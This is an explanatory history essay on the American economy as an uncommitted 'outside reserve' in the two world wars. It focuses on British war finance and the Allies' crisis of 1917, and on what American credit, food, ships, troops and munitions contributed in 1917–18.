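# American industrial mobilization as the outside reserve in the two world wars

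## What does it mean to call the American economy an outside reserve?

An outside reserve is a large economy that is not yet committed to a war and could change the balance between those already fighting if it came in. The American economy was in this position early in both world wars. It was the largest in the world, but when the United States entered each war, Germany's opponents had been fighting for more than two years and were putting a far larger share of their output into war. The term comes from the battlefield, where a general holds some troops back and sends them in at the critical moment. The comparison fails in one respect, since nobody in London or Paris could order the American economy into action.

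The First World War began in the summer of 1914. Germany, Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire, joined by Bulgaria in 1915, formed the Central Powers. France, Britain and Russia led the Allies, and Italy joined them in 1915. German generals planned to beat France within six weeks but failed, and the armies in the west dug in. The United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, two years and eight months after the fighting began. Revolution took Russia out of the war that same year. The war ended in November 1918. As Broadberry and Harrison (2005) point out in *The Economics of World War I*, the United States never signed an alliance with Britain and France, but the term "Allies" usually includes it.

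The Second World War in Europe began in September 1939, when Germany invaded Poland, and Britain and France declared war on Germany. Germany defeated France in June 1940, and for the next year Britain and its empire had no other great power as an ally. In June 1941 Germany attacked the Soviet Union. Japan, at war with China since 1937, bombed the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Within days, its Axis partners Germany and Italy declared war on the United States. American goods were already reaching Britain under Lend-Lease, a programme begun in March 1941 that supplied allies without requiring cash payment. Germany surrendered in May 1945 and Japan that August.

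### Weights from outside Europe

The idea of an outside reserve comes from writing on the European balance of power, above all by the German historian Ludwig Dehio. *The Precarious Balance* (Dehio, 1962), the English version of his main work, published in 1948, covers the period from the French invasion of Italy in 1494 to the fall of Hitler. In that time, Spain under Charles V and Philip II, France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, and Germany on two occasions tried to gain hegemony, meaning mastery over the other states. Each was the strongest power on the continent when it tried, and each lost to a coalition.

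In an essay quoted at length in Majocchi's *Ludwig Dehio* (1988), Dehio argued that the coalitions always won because they could always throw into the scales "new weights, taken from the fringes of Europe and from the world beyond". The sea powers on the western edge, Britain above all, brought in the wealth of overseas territories, and Russia, on the eastern edge, brought in the resources of the Eurasian landmass. But the powers on the edges grew with every war, and by 1945 they dwarfed the states whose independence they had preserved.

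Dehio treated American entry as a break in this history. In a 1951 lecture to German historians, which Majocchi reprints, he said that the First World War was the first in which Europe had failed to defeat a bid for hegemony by its own efforts. This can be reconciled with the claim that help had always come from outside, because Britain and Russia, unlike the United States, were European powers with a stake in every European quarrel, despite their possessions elsewhere.

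Thompson (1992), in *Dehio, Long Cycles, and the Geohistorical Context of Structural Transition*, tested several of Dehio's generalizations using counts of armies and warships from 1494 to 1945. Power on the European continent and power at sea peaked alternately, and the rise of a continental challenger helped concentrate sea power again. This supports the pattern Dehio described, but it does not show that any particular coalition would have lost without its newcomer. Six bids for mastery, each with its own complex causes, are also weak evidence for a general law.

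Dehio's subject was geography and the interests of states. Paul Kennedy (1989), in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, first published in 1987, looked instead at production. A critical review by the American economist Walt Rostow, *Beware of Historians Bearing False Analogies* (1988), described the book's grand theme as the link between the fortunes of the major powers and their relative economic strength and technical skill. Kennedy found a strong correlation between the outcome of the great coalition wars and the productive resources that each side mobilized. An economy that stays at peace is not mobilized, so it adds nothing to either side. His account of 1919 to 1942 has a section on "The Offstage Superpowers", the United States and the Soviet Union. The phrase comes close to what "outside reserve" means here, but it also covers the Soviet Union, which was another large uncommitted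 economy until June 1941.

### The size of the American economy

The usual measure of the reserve's size is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Broadberry and Harrison give GDP figures for 1913, and Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, gives them for 1938. Both use international dollars at 1990 prices, a unit that adjusts for inflation and for differences in price levels between countries.

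| GDP, $ billion at 1990 prices | 1913 (Broadberry and Harrison) | 1938 (Harrison) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 512 | 800 |
| Russia / Soviet Union | 258 | 359 |
| Germany | 244 | 351 |
| Britain | 226 | 284 |
| France | 139 | 186 |
| Austria-Hungary / Austria | 101 | 24 |
| Italy | 91 | 141 |
| Japan | 77 | 169 |

In 1913 the American economy was twice the size of Germany's and produced nearly a fifth of world output. In 1938 it was larger than those of Germany, Austria, Italy and Japan combined. Harrison warns that such estimates are only indicative, but the 1913 gap is wide enough that the American economy would still have been larger than Germany's even if the figures were off by a good deal.

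Output per head matters as well. In 1913 Britain's colonies, excluding self-governing dominions such as Canada, had about 380 million people, eight times Britain's population, but produced only slightly more. Most of that output kept the colonial populations alive, and no government could have turned much of it into shells. Broadberry and Harrison (2008), in *Economics of the World Wars*, call the level of development a multiplier of size: rich countries raised soldiers, taxes and output for war out of proportion to their GDP. The United States was both large and rich, with output per head of about $5,300 in 1913, against $3,650 in Germany and $1,490 in Russia.

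In 1939 the United States had not yet turned the size of its economy into military strength. It spent 1 per cent of its national income on the military, while Germany spent 23 per cent. Applied to Harrison's GDP figures for that year, those shares come to roughly $9 billion and $88 billion, so the United States spent about a tenth as much as Germany on the military with an economy more than twice as large. Latent capacity is what an economy could produce for war if it were turned to that purpose, and nearly all American capacity was latent.

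### Slack, diversion and conversion time

An economy can find resources for war by using what stands idle or by taking what is already in use.

Slack means idle workers and plant, which can go into war work without leaving civilians worse off. The United States had a great deal of it in 1938, after almost a decade of depression, and much more than the other great powers, according to Harrison. Between 1939 and 1941 American GDP rose from $869 billion to $1,094 billion, while the military share went from 1 to 11 per cent. War output and the rest of GDP therefore each grew by about $110 billion. Not all of this growth came from slack, since new factories and longer hours also contributed, but for two years living standards rose while the country armed.

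Diversion means moving workers, plant and materials out of civilian production, which leaves less for civilians. In the First World War, for example, American output barely grew between 1916 and 1918, from 111.5 to 113.2 (1913 = 100), while government spending rose from 1.5 to 16.6 per cent of GDP. The output left for everyone else fell from about 110 to about 94, or by a seventh. This rough calculation probably overstates the sacrifice, because some of what private firms made in 1916 was already munitions for the Allies. Broadberry and Harrison describe a boom before 1917 in which high wages drew American workers into munitions factories without any government direction.

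Whichever way the resources come, they arrive with a delay. An idle steelworker has to learn to build aircraft, and a finished aircraft still needs a crew and a ship to carry its fuel. Conversion time is the interval between the decision to mobilize and the arrival of useful quantities at the front. Military spending took 2 per cent of American national income in 1940, 11 per cent in 1941, 32 per cent in 1942 and 43 per cent in 1943. Factories delivered about 1,400 combat aircraft in December 1941, the month of Pearl Harbor, and a monthly average of about 2,100 in 1942 and 6,200 in 1944. The United States was the richest country in the world, had idle capacity and began mobilizing before it was formally at war, but it still needed about three years to go from a token effort to nearly its full one.

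### Two meanings of "decisive"

People who call American resources decisive may mean that the Allies would not have won without them. Or they may mean, more loosely, that those resources brought victory sooner or reduced Allied deaths. The two claims require quite different evidence, and much of the argument among historians comes from confusing them.

Raymond Goldsmith, an economist who had helped to manage the American war economy, wrote in 1946 that the Allies eventually won the Second World War because they, and the United States in particular, could produce "more, and vastly more, munitions than the Axis". Broadberry and Harrison quote him alongside the historian Richard Overy, who objects that such a view leaves no room for the moral, political, technical and organizational factors on which national war efforts also depended. Goldsmith, however, was explaining only how the Allies went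 on to win, not what had saved them from defeat in the early years.

Broadberry and Harrison cite Niall Ferguson's remark that, to an economic historian, the result of the First World War looks inevitable from the moment Britain came in. If that were right, American entry in 1917 could have been decisive only in the looser sense. They themselves write that American entry "sealed the Central Powers' fate", which could be read in either sense.

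A negotiated peace in 1917 or 1918 that left Germany holding part of what it had conquered would have been neither victory nor defeat for the Allies. The strict claim therefore requires showing only that the Allies could not have won alone, which is easier than showing that Germany would have beaten them.

In what follows, "decisive" has the strict sense.

### Five conditions

An economy must meet five conditions to be a reserve that can tip a war; size alone is not enough. Dehio and the economic historians supply most of the reasoning behind these conditions, though none of them gives this list. The list can be used to assess any economy that might play the role America did.

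1. The reserve is large relative to the gap between the two sides. It need not outweigh either of them. If one side can field 100 units of strength and the other 90, a newcomer who brings 20 to the weaker side reverses the order. In 1938 Germany, Austria and Italy together out-produced Britain by some $230 billion, and American GDP was more than three times that gap. The comparison has to be with what the newcomer commits, however, and not with what it owns.

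2. It lies out of the enemy's reach. Soviet GDP fell by a third between 1940 and 1942, under German invasion, while American GDP rose by almost a third. The Atlantic and the Allied navies allowed American factories to expand undisturbed.

3. Its output is convertible to war use. Russia in 1914 looked like a giant, but much of its economy was peasant farming. When the towns stopped making goods that peasants wanted to buy, the peasants stopped selling food, and Broadberry and Harrison compare peasant agriculture in wartime to a neutral trading partner. American farmers responded to higher prices by growing more.

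4. Its government and people are willing to enter. No table of GDP measures this. Dehio thought the United States had a hard interest of state in stopping any one power from uniting Europe, and complained that Germans after 1918 put American intervention down to propaganda and greed, as many Americans did too. Distance works against willingness. In the First World War, as Broadberry and Harrison show, countries far from the fighting put a smaller proportion of their men into uniform than equally rich countries close to it. The ocean that protected the American economy also made the war easier to stay out of.

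5. It can deliver before those already fighting give way. Here the reserve's conversion time has to be shorter than its partners' endurance, and a reserve has little control over the latter. Germany and Japan sought quick victories in the Second World War precisely because they could not win a long one, and Harrison gives much of the credit for frustrating them to an unexpected Allied capacity to delay defeat and win time. A reserve that needs twenty-four months to arm is no use to partners who can last eighteen, whatever its GDP. Money and goods already in stock travel faster than new armies, though, so a reserve can begin to count well before it has finished converting.

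## How close were the Allies to collapse before America entered in 1917?

For the first thirty-two months of the First World War the United States was neutral, and the Allies bought American shells, wheat, cotton and steel as ordinary customers, paying in dollars. By the spring of 1917 Britain, which was paying for almost all of these purchases, had nearly run out of ways to get dollars. German submarines were sinking merchant ships far faster than shipyards could replace them, a revolution had overthrown the Russian Tsar, and within weeks a large part of the French army would refuse to attack. The Allies were plainly in serious trouble, but historians dispute what would have happened if America had stayed out, and most of that argument is about money.

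### How Britain paid

Britain needed dollars to buy shells from American factories. In peacetime it could earn them by exporting, but its imports from the United States rose from $674 million in 1914 to at least $1.1 billion in 1915, far more than its exports covered. Britain could fill the gap by shipping gold, selling British investors' American shares and bonds, or borrowing in New York. If these together were not enough, the pound would fall against the dollar.

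Under the gold standard, even a small fall in the pound was alarming. Britain and the United States each exchanged their currency for a fixed weight of gold, which made a pound worth $4.86½. If the rate moved more than a few cents from that, traders normally found it cheaper to ship gold than to change money, and the rate moved back. A lasting gap meant that too little gold was moving to close it. In the panic of August 1914, London banks called in their American loans and pushed the pound above $5. It had fallen to $4.80 by early 1915 and stood at $4.76 that August (Daniel Larsen, *Plotting for Peace*, 2021, opening chapter, "The First Year of War").

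In July 1915 the British Treasury persuaded the Prudential, an insurance company with $40 million of American investments, to let it borrow against them. The money held up the pound for a few weeks. For the next two years, Britain covered its deficit mainly by selling or borrowing against such investments.

J. P. Morgan and Co., the most powerful American bank, handled the buying and much of the borrowing for the Allies. British departments had been bidding against one another and against their allies for the same goods, so in January 1915 the army and the Admiralty made Morgan's their purchasing agent. France did the same that spring. Kemp (2015), in *House of Morgan*, estimates that the bank bought $3 billion of goods, about half of all Allied purchases in the period, for a commission of 1 per cent. At its busiest it bought, insured and shipped $10 million of goods a day.

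In October 1915 Morgan's sold the American public the first big Allied loan, $500 million for Britain and France jointly, backed only by the two governments' promise to pay. Britain's share, about £51 million, would have covered little more than a month of its American spending at the following summer's pace. Morgan's floated five public loans for the Allies between October 1915 and February 1917, worth $1.4 billion in total. Investors insisted on collateral for every loan after the first (Roberts 1998, *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?*).

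According to the Federal Reserve Board (1917), the United States took in about $870 million of gold, net of what it sent out, between the outbreak of war and the end of 1916. Over the same period, Americans bought back some $2.25 billion of American securities from foreign owners and bought about $2 billion of securities issued by foreign governments and companies. These totals cover all foreigners, not only the British, but they show how heavily foreign buyers of American goods relied on assets they could sell only once.

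### Why the money ran down

Britain used up the same holdings whether it sold its American securities or borrowed against them. The Treasury could raise dollars from an American railway bond by selling it or by pledging it as collateral for a loan, but it could not sell a pledged bond until it had repaid the loan. Lenders also wanted a margin of safety. When Morgan's raised $100 million for the French government in 1916, France had to guarantee that the securities behind the loan would stay worth 20 per cent more than the loan. On those terms, $150 million of securities would support only $125 million of borrowing.

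Britain held nearly $18 billion of foreign investments in 1913, more than a year and a half of national output, but only about $4.25 billion of that was in the United States, mostly in railways. American investors had little experience of investing abroad and could, at most, be persuaded to consider Canada. Larsen concludes that if they had been willing to buy British holdings elsewhere, the Allies could have paid for several years of American imports.

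Britain was also paying for its allies. John Maynard Keynes, the economist who drafted the Treasury's wartime loan agreements, recalled in *Cancellation* (1928) that Russia and Belgium needed help first, and eventually all the allies did. Britain paid Russia's bills in the United States as well as its own, so part of the money it raised on British-owned securities in New York bought goods for the Russian army.

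The orders kept growing. As Chancellor of the Exchequer until May 1915, David Lloyd George had ended the Treasury's control over war spending. He then took over the new Ministry of Munitions, which had placed $500 million of orders in America by October. When Reginald McKenna, his successor at the Treasury, asked him to cut them, Lloyd George refused.

### The warnings of autumn 1916

In September 1916 the US Congress, angry about Britain's blockade and its blacklist of firms that traded with Germany, gave President Woodrow Wilson powers to retaliate against British trade. The British cabinet set up a committee of officials to assess how much Britain depended on the United States and whether it could hit back. Erik Sass (2016), in *Brits Fear Growing Dependence On U.S.*, gives the fullest account of what the committee heard. One member, Lord Eustace Percy, recorded that "our dependence was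 so vital and complete" that considering reprisals was folly. Losing American steel, wheat, cotton and lubricants would "practically stop the war". The Board of Trade, the ministry for commerce, agreed that nobody else could replace the Americans as suppliers of many goods.

*The United States' Entry into the First World War* (2018) gives a slightly less bleak version of the findings. British officials thought they could make up the lost supplies if they cornered the remaining world markets. But this would take time and more merchant ships, and they expected Britain to need American goods again before long.

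Keynes told the committee that Britain had spent $1 billion in America between May and September and had borrowed two-fifths of it there. He expected Britain to spend another $1.5 billion in the six months to March 1917 and to borrow five-sixths of that, or about $1.25 billion. This was nearly as much as the Allies raised in all five of their public loans. On 16 October McKenna warned the cabinet that by the following June, or earlier, the American president would be able "to dictate his own terms to us".

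Borrowing on this scale required lenders who would accept less than full collateral, and Morgan's planned to sell unsecured short-term British Treasury bills in New York. On 28 November, according to the *Federal Reserve Bulletin* (1917), the Federal Reserve Board advised American banks against putting more money into such paper. The Board gave its banking reasons in its annual report for 1916. Since June 1914 the banks' holdings of bonds and shares, apart from US government bonds, had grown from 124 to 150 per cent of their capital and surplus, and a bank with its money tied up abroad might run short of cash at home. If investors could absorb no more foreign loans, the Board preferred that American exports shrink or that foreigners pay in gold.

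According to Kemp, Wilson pressed the Board to issue the warning, and the writer Ron Chernow has speculated that he wanted to force the Allies into peace negotiations. Hansard (1916), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that McKenna told the House of Commons on 4 December that the government had dropped the plan. Prime Minister H. H. Asquith's government collapsed that week. Lloyd George replaced him, and McKenna lost his post.

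### How many weeks were left?

Without the Treasury bills, Britain relied on an overdraft with New York bankers, arranged through Morgan's, which stood at about $400 million when the United States entered the war in April 1917. In *The British Ambassador (Spring Rice) to the Secretary of State*, Cecil Spring Rice told the Americans that his government had borrowed the money mainly to keep the other Allies going. It was a call loan, repayable whenever the lenders asked, and Britain had pledged $400 million of securities against it.

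The best evidence on what remained is a confidential British Treasury memorandum of July 1917, which Walter Hines Page, the American ambassador in London, cabled home in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State*. The Treasury had bought or borrowed $1.9 billion of dollar securities from the British public, in addition to those that private owners had already sold.

| What the Treasury had done with the securities by July 1917 | $ million |
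|---|---|
| Sold in New York | 750 |
| Pledged against loans | 600 |
| Pledged against the call loan | 400 |
| Still in hand | 150 |

Britain paid out $1,131 million in New York between 1 April and 14 July, about $75 million a week. The Dublin Review of Books gives the same weekly figure for 1917 in its review of Adam Tooze's *The Deluge* (2014), a history of the war and its aftermath.

These accounts allow a rough estimate of how long Britain could have kept going without help. In those fifteen weeks it shipped $246 million in gold and sold $58 million of securities, and it still had the $150 million left. So on 1 April it had about $450 million that it could readily spend, enough for six weeks at its actual rate of spending. That rate may have been higher because American government loans had begun to arrive. At the $58 million a week that Keynes had forecast in October, the money would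 have lasted nearly eight weeks. Either way, it would have run out before June, the date McKenna had given.

Britain also had about £140 million (about $670 million) in gold, held by the Bank of England, the commercial banks and the Treasury. This reserve backed the currency and equalled only 6 per cent of what British banks owed. The Treasury thought that spending much of it would destroy confidence in the pound.

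Page had described the danger on 5 March, a month before America declared war. He reported that Britain and France needed their gold at home and that submarines had made it too risky to ship. He expected Allied orders to fall to the bare minimum and American trade to suffer a panic. Page favoured large credits to the Allies and suggested that going to war might be the only way to prevent the panic, so he had reason to exaggerate. But four days later he reported that the governor of the Bank of England had confirmed his main points and did not know how Britain would pay for goods it had already ordered.

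### Submarines, Russia and the French army

On 5 April 1917 the British foreign secretary, Arthur Balfour, told the Americans that the Allies' most urgent need was shipping, followed by money (Balfour, 1917, *British Foreign Secretary Arthur J. Balfour to American Ambassador to Great Britain*).

Germany had begun sinking merchant ships without warning on 1 February, hoping to starve Britain into making peace. The figures below cover ships of all nations. The January, February and April figures come from Divernet's *List of Shipwrecks in 1917 World War 1*. The March figure is an early count by the American admiral William Sims, in *Rear Admiral William S. Sims to Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels* (1917).

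| Month, 1917 | Tons of shipping lost |
|---|---|
| January | 368,521 |
| February | 540,006 |
| March | 571,000 |
| April | 881,027 |

New ships replaced only a small part of the shipping losses. Losses averaged 670,000 tons a month between February and 20 June, including ordinary accidents at sea, according to Crawford (1917) in *Sir Richard F. Crawford, British Commercial Attaché at Washington, to President Woodrow Wilson*. British yards were building 100,000 tons a month, and the rest of the world outside America at most 40,000. The Allies had little shipping to spare, since about half of the British merchant fleet was already working for the armed forces or for other Allies.

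Sims, whom the US Navy had sent to London, cabled on 14 April 1917 that the submarines were "the real crisis of the war" and that Britain had only three weeks' grain, apart from what was in the shops. Most ships were still getting through, so this did not mean that Britain would starve in three weeks, but it had almost no reserve if fewer arrived. In a 1919 article, preserved in Papers Past's *The U-Boat War*, Sims recalled the British naval chief, Admiral John Jellicoe, telling him that Germany would win unless the losses stopped soon. His cable at the time was nearly as grim. Losses fell after April, and the convoys the Allies introduced that spring had much to do with it.

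Russia's Tsar had abdicated in March. The new government promised to keep fighting, but Sims reported insubordination in some of the armies and a mutiny in the Baltic Fleet in which eighty-five senior officers were murdered. Russia still tied down a large part of the German army. It also relied on British money more than any other ally did. Between April and mid-July 1917, Britain lent Russia £78 million, more than it lent to France or Italy.

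The French crisis came just after the American declaration of war. In mid-April General Robert Nivelle launched an offensive on the river Aisne that he had promised would break the German line within two days. It failed, with more than 100,000 French casualties. In May and June soldiers in roughly half of the army's divisions refused orders to attack. Most of them were still willing to defend their trenches, so the front held, and the Germans did not learn how serious the mutinies were in time to exploit them. General Philippe Pétain, who replaced Nivelle, called off large attacks and gave the men better food and more leave. Courts martial sentenced more than 500 men to death, but the army carried out fewer than one in ten of the sentences. Pétain planned to wait for tanks and for the Americans.

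### What would "collapse" have meant?

Kathleen Burk, whose *Britain, America and the Sinews of War* (1985) covers British war finance in America, treats the shortage of dollars as a threat to the whole Allied war effort, as do Tooze and Larsen. Tooze makes the strongest claim. According to StrategyPage's review of *The Deluge*, he argues that the Allies were months from bankruptcy and that Wilson would have dictated a compromise peace if Germany had not turned to unrestricted submarine warfare.

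Larsen shows that in 1916 Asquith and McKenna secretly supported Wilson's efforts to call a peace conference, because the Treasury feared a financial catastrophe. Lloyd George and the generals wanted to fight on, and they had the advantage of reading American diplomatic telegrams that British codebreakers had deciphered. Doenecke (2025), reviewing the book, describes the codebreakers as sabotaging the negotiations. Lloyd George thought the Treasury was raising a false alarm, and said of one of its warnings that "the same fears were expressed on the outbreak of war". Larsen thinks he had learned the wrong lesson from 1914, when the panic sent money rushing into London rather than out of it.

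The opposing view is that Britain could have worked around the shortage and kept fighting on a smaller scale. Niall Ferguson's view that the war's result was settled once Britain joined depends on a claim like this. Britain had three options, and each would have given it some time.

Britain could have bought less from America. American munitions cost more than British ones, and at the end of 1915 both J.P. Morgan and Lloyd George's own agent in America advised him to stop ordering them because the factories were full. Food, cotton and oil were harder to do without. The committee of October 1916 considered a complete end to American trade, so its findings do not show how large a cut Britain could have survived.

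Britain could have let the pound fall. Every other belligerent had left the gold standard in 1914 and kept fighting. Of the $1,131 million that Britain paid out in New York in the spring and early summer of 1917, $529 million went on buying pounds to hold up the exchange rate. Some of that money paid for the Allies' wheat, but some went on a policy that Britain could have dropped. But a lower pound would not have produced more dollars, and it would have made every American purchase more expensive. It might also have scared foreigners into withdrawing their money from London, where the Bank of England had estimated their deposits in 1915 at $500 million or more. France and Italy would have suffered too. In a telegram printed in *The British Embassy to the Department of State* (1917), the Chancellor of the Exchequer told Washington in August 1917 that the other Allied currencies depended entirely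 on the pound's rate in New York.

Britain could also have pledged more assets. It had the gold behind its currency and billions in investments outside the United States, if lenders in New York would take them. Spring Rice let slip that when America entered the war his government had abandoned "financial expedients previously contemplated", so the Treasury still had some options. The market for foreign loans may also have been about to ease. On 9 March 1917, four weeks before America declared war, the Federal Reserve Board announced that people had misunderstood its November warning and that it now endorsed foreign loans, according to a press cable in Papers Past's *Misunderstood*.

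Some of the most alarming statements also come from people who were asking for money. In a July 1917 memorandum, the Treasury warned that the Allies' finances would collapse in a matter "not of months but of days" unless Washington paid. But that motive cannot explain the very similar warnings of October 1916, which officials wrote for one another in secret.

Keynes took a position between the two camps in 1928. He wrote that when America entered the war, Britain could still just about pay for its own war effort but could no longer pay for its allies'. He was arguing at the time that America should cancel the war debts, and the claim that Britain had borrowed for others helped his case. Still, the overdraft and the loans to Russia support his account.

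If he was right, continued American neutrality would at first have meant a smaller war effort, with the earliest cuts falling on Russia, Italy and France. The financial evidence gives much weaker support for outright defeat. Only the submarines directly threatened Britain with defeat, and Germany was itself desperately short of food. A negotiated peace is the most plausible of the bad outcomes, but ministers would have had to choose it, and by 1917 those who favoured it were out of office. Lloyd George would probably have tried to fight on with less, but it is hard to see how he could have won while Russia was leaving the war and the French army was unwilling to attack.

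## What did American entry change in 1917 and 1918?

The United States declared war on 6 April 1917 with plenty of money, farms and steel mills but an army of only 200,000 men. Its money and supplies helped the Allies well before its army did. Treasury credits began within three weeks, the first destroyers arrived within a month, and American farms and factories kept supplying what the Allies had already been buying. American soldiers did not reach France in large numbers until the early summer of 1918, and most of the guns and aircraft that American factories were making for them had not arrived when the fighting stopped on 11 November.

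### Credit and escorts

When America entered the war, Britain had enough ready dollars left for about six weeks. On 24 April 1917 Congress authorized the US Treasury to lend the Allies $3 billion, and Britain received the first $200 million the next day. From then on the American government sold its own bonds to Americans and lent the proceeds to the Allied governments, which spent most of the money in the United States. British officials no longer had to find private lenders in New York or collateral for their loans.

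The best source for the American effort is *The War with Germany* (Ayres, 1919), the War Department's statistical summary. It puts the loans paid out by the spring of 1919 at $8.85 billion, more than six times what the five public loans of 1915–17 had raised. Britain was the largest borrower, followed by France and Italy. Britain also kept lending to its own allies. Estimates that Broadberry and Harrison reproduce put British advances over the whole war at $8.7 billion, close to the American total of $9.5 billion. American credit therefore helped the whole coalition, partly through London.

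The American government financed the war, including these loans, mostly by borrowing from the public. Rockoff (2004), in *Until It's Over, Over There*, attributes 58 per cent of the finance to this borrowing, 22 per cent to taxes and 20 per cent to newly created money. The Federal Reserve, which had warned banks against unsecured Allied debt in November 1916, now helped the government to borrow. Tallman and Jacobson (2015), in *The Federal Reserve System and World War I*, explain that the Federal Reserve lent to banks against government debt at rates so low that a bank could profit by borrowing to buy more of it. Prices roughly doubled over the war years, so Americans also paid for the war through inflation.

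At sea, the Allies were just beginning to group merchant ships into convoys escorted by warships. A submarine was not much more likely to find forty ships sailing together than one, and if it attacked, the escorts could attack it. Six American destroyers reached Queenstown, on the south coast of Ireland, on 4 May 1917, and about thirty-five were working from there by the end of August. The British had decided to try convoys before any of them arrived, and the Royal Navy supplied most of the escorts throughout the war, so the American ships mainly helped to extend a system that would have existed without them. Broadberry and Harrison (2018), in *New eBook*, credit the convoys with keeping up Britain's food imports.

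### Food, raw materials and ships

American wheat harvests were poor in both 1916 and 1917, so the grain shipped across the Atlantic the following winter came largely from what Americans would otherwise have eaten. The Food Administration, a new agency under Herbert Hoover, guaranteed farmers a high price for wheat and asked households to give up wheat and meat on certain days. Farming lost only 1.4 per cent of its workers between 1914 and 1918, according to Rockoff, while the armed forces grew by nearly 3 million.

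Explosives were the biggest American contribution to the fighting before American troops arrived in strength. From April 1917 to the armistice, American plants made 632 million pounds of smokeless powder, the propellant that drives a shell or bullet out of the gun, almost exactly as much as Britain and France made together. About half of Britain's supply in 1917 came from the United States, as did more than a third of France's in 1918. British money had paid for some of the American powder plants, so powder production was already under way when the United States entered the war.

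Ships were harder to find. Ayres traces where the army got its fleet:

- The government's new shipbuilding agency, the Emergency Fleet Corporation, handed over nearly a million tons of new vessels.
- Officials took nearly a million and a half tons out of America's own import and export trades.
- The government seized German liners in American ports and used them as troopships, and it took over Dutch steamers and chartered Scandinavian and Japanese ones.

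More of the fleet therefore came from diversion than from new construction. Hog Island, a giant government-built shipyard near Philadelphia, delivered its first ship in December 1918, after the war had ended.

Even this fleet could not carry the whole army. Of every hundred American soldiers who went to France, 49 travelled in British ships and 45 in American ones. Britain had to provide about half of the transport while it was still short of ships to import its own food.

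### Two million soldiers

By the end of 1917 only 194,000 American soldiers had sailed. Neither the Americans nor the Allies had expected the numbers to grow as large as they did. The Allies did not ask for every man who could be sent until the Germans broke through the British line in March 1918, and Britain then provided many more ships. In May more than twice as many men sailed as in April. Departures peaked at 306,000 in July.

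| 1918 | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American divisions in France | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 18 | 25 | 29 | 35 | 39 | 42 |

These monthly counts come from Ayres's list of divisions. An American division had about 28,000 men, roughly twice as many as a British one and more than twice as many as a French or German one. Just over 2 million American soldiers reached France, and 1.39 million of them fought. Submarines sank no American troop transport on the way to France, but one sank the *Tuscania*, a British liner carrying American soldiers, in February 1918.

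### Why so few of the weapons were American

American soldiers fought mainly with other countries' heavy weapons. Ayres gives these figures for the American forces in France:

| | Total | American-made |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery pieces received by the armistice | 3,499 | 477 |
| Artillery pieces used on the firing line | 2,251 | 130 |
| Artillery rounds fired, including in training | 8,116,000 | 208,327 |
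| Aircraft sent to the front | 2,698 | 667 |

The tanks that American troops used in combat were French and British. American factories did much better with small arms, making more rifles during the country's nineteen months at war than British or French factories did in that time. They also produced 227,000 machine guns by the end of 1918, though the new Browning models were first used in combat in September.

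One reason for the shortage of heavy weapons was that the economy had little slack left. Unemployment fell from 7.9 per cent in 1914 to 5.1 per cent in 1916 and 1.4 per cent in 1918. Nonfarm employment grew by 2.5 million workers in the first two years of the European war but by only 790,000 in the next two. Rockoff shows that steel output and overall industrial production had practically peaked by April 1917. Making more guns therefore meant making less of something else or building new factories that might not be ready in time.

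By 1917 American industry was well prepared to make steel, powder and shells, because the Allies had been ordering them since 1914. It was much less prepared to make artillery and aircraft. The army needed about 3,200 light field guns to equip 42 divisions, including reserves and guns in transit. After that, replacements would take only about 100 a month, but equipping the divisions quickly required factories that could make 300 or 400 a month, which the United States did not have. In June 1917 the army decided to keep its own guns for training and buy French and British ones for the front, sending steel, copper and other materials in exchange. This was a sensible division of labour because ships were scarce and French gun factories were already running.

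American plants finished only 1,642 complete artillery pieces for the army before the armistice. Hundreds more were waiting for a single missing part. Aircraft were also delayed. The army had 55 aeroplanes in April 1917, and a scientific committee judged 51 of them obsolete and the other four nearly so. Designers then had to rework European models to take American engines. The new engine made one of these, the Bristol fighter, too heavy to fly safely. The first American-built combat aircraft, a version of the British De Havilland 4, reached the front on 10 August 1918.

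Some of this delay was probably unavoidable, since Britain had had longer to build up production. Ayres compares each country's first twenty months at war and finds that Britain made more light guns, but the United States made more heavy guns and more light and heavy shells.

#### The Bethlehem claim

An article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online is almost certainly wrong to say that one American company, Bethlehem Steel, made more than 65 per cent of all the finished artillery the Allied nations produced between April 1917 and the armistice. French and British factories supplied about 3,000 guns to the American army alone, so Bethlehem would have needed to make at least 5,600 to reach 65 per cent, even if those factories had made no others. All American plants together completed 1,642 for the army. That figure leaves out guns for the navy and the Allies, but those could hardly make up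 the difference, since the French and British were also equipping their own, much larger armies.

The article also credits Bethlehem with 65 per cent of American gun forgings, the rough steel shapes that factories make into gun barrels. That figure is believable, and the larger claim may be a garbled version of it.

#### The War Industries Board

The government set up the War Industries Board in July 1917 to sort out the competing demands of the army, the navy and the Allies. It had little power over any of them until early 1918, when President Wilson gave it a strong chairman, the financier Bernard Baruch. The board ranked contracts by urgency, and firms were supposed to fill the most urgent first. Its 57 commodity committees negotiated with trade associations. The navy went on bargaining with its own suppliers. The board took control of all steel only in June, five months before the armistice.

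Rockoff credits the conversion mainly to high prices and profits rather than to Baruch, whom admirers later described as the man who had brought order to the war economy. He notes that output was no higher under Baruch than when the United States entered the war. This evidence is not quite conclusive, because the board's main job was to steer steel towards the right uses, which total output does not measure. But given the dates, the board is unlikely to have made a large difference.

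Priorities could also do harm. In the winter of 1917–18, railway officials gave priority to any wagon marked as war cargo, and long lines of loaded wagons piled up near a few eastern ports with nobody to unload them. Coal could not get through, so factories closed. The government took over the railways, and industrial production recovered.

In 1918 the United States spent about 17 per cent of its GDP on its own war effort and lent another 5 per cent to its allies. Federal spending peaked in January 1919, two months after the armistice. The second mobilization, in the 1940s, started earlier and went much further.

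### What changed when America replaced Russia

Russia's new Bolshevik government stopped fighting at the end of 1917 and made peace with Germany in March 1918. The Allies thus lost Russia, their most populous great power, a few months after gaining the United States, the richest. Broadberry and Harrison measure the effect by dividing the Allies' resources by those of the Central Powers. The table counts only the great powers, with Britain, France and Russia (later the United States) on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other.

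| Allies' resources for each unit held by the Central Powers | November 1914 | November 1916 | November 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| GDP | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| GDP per head | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

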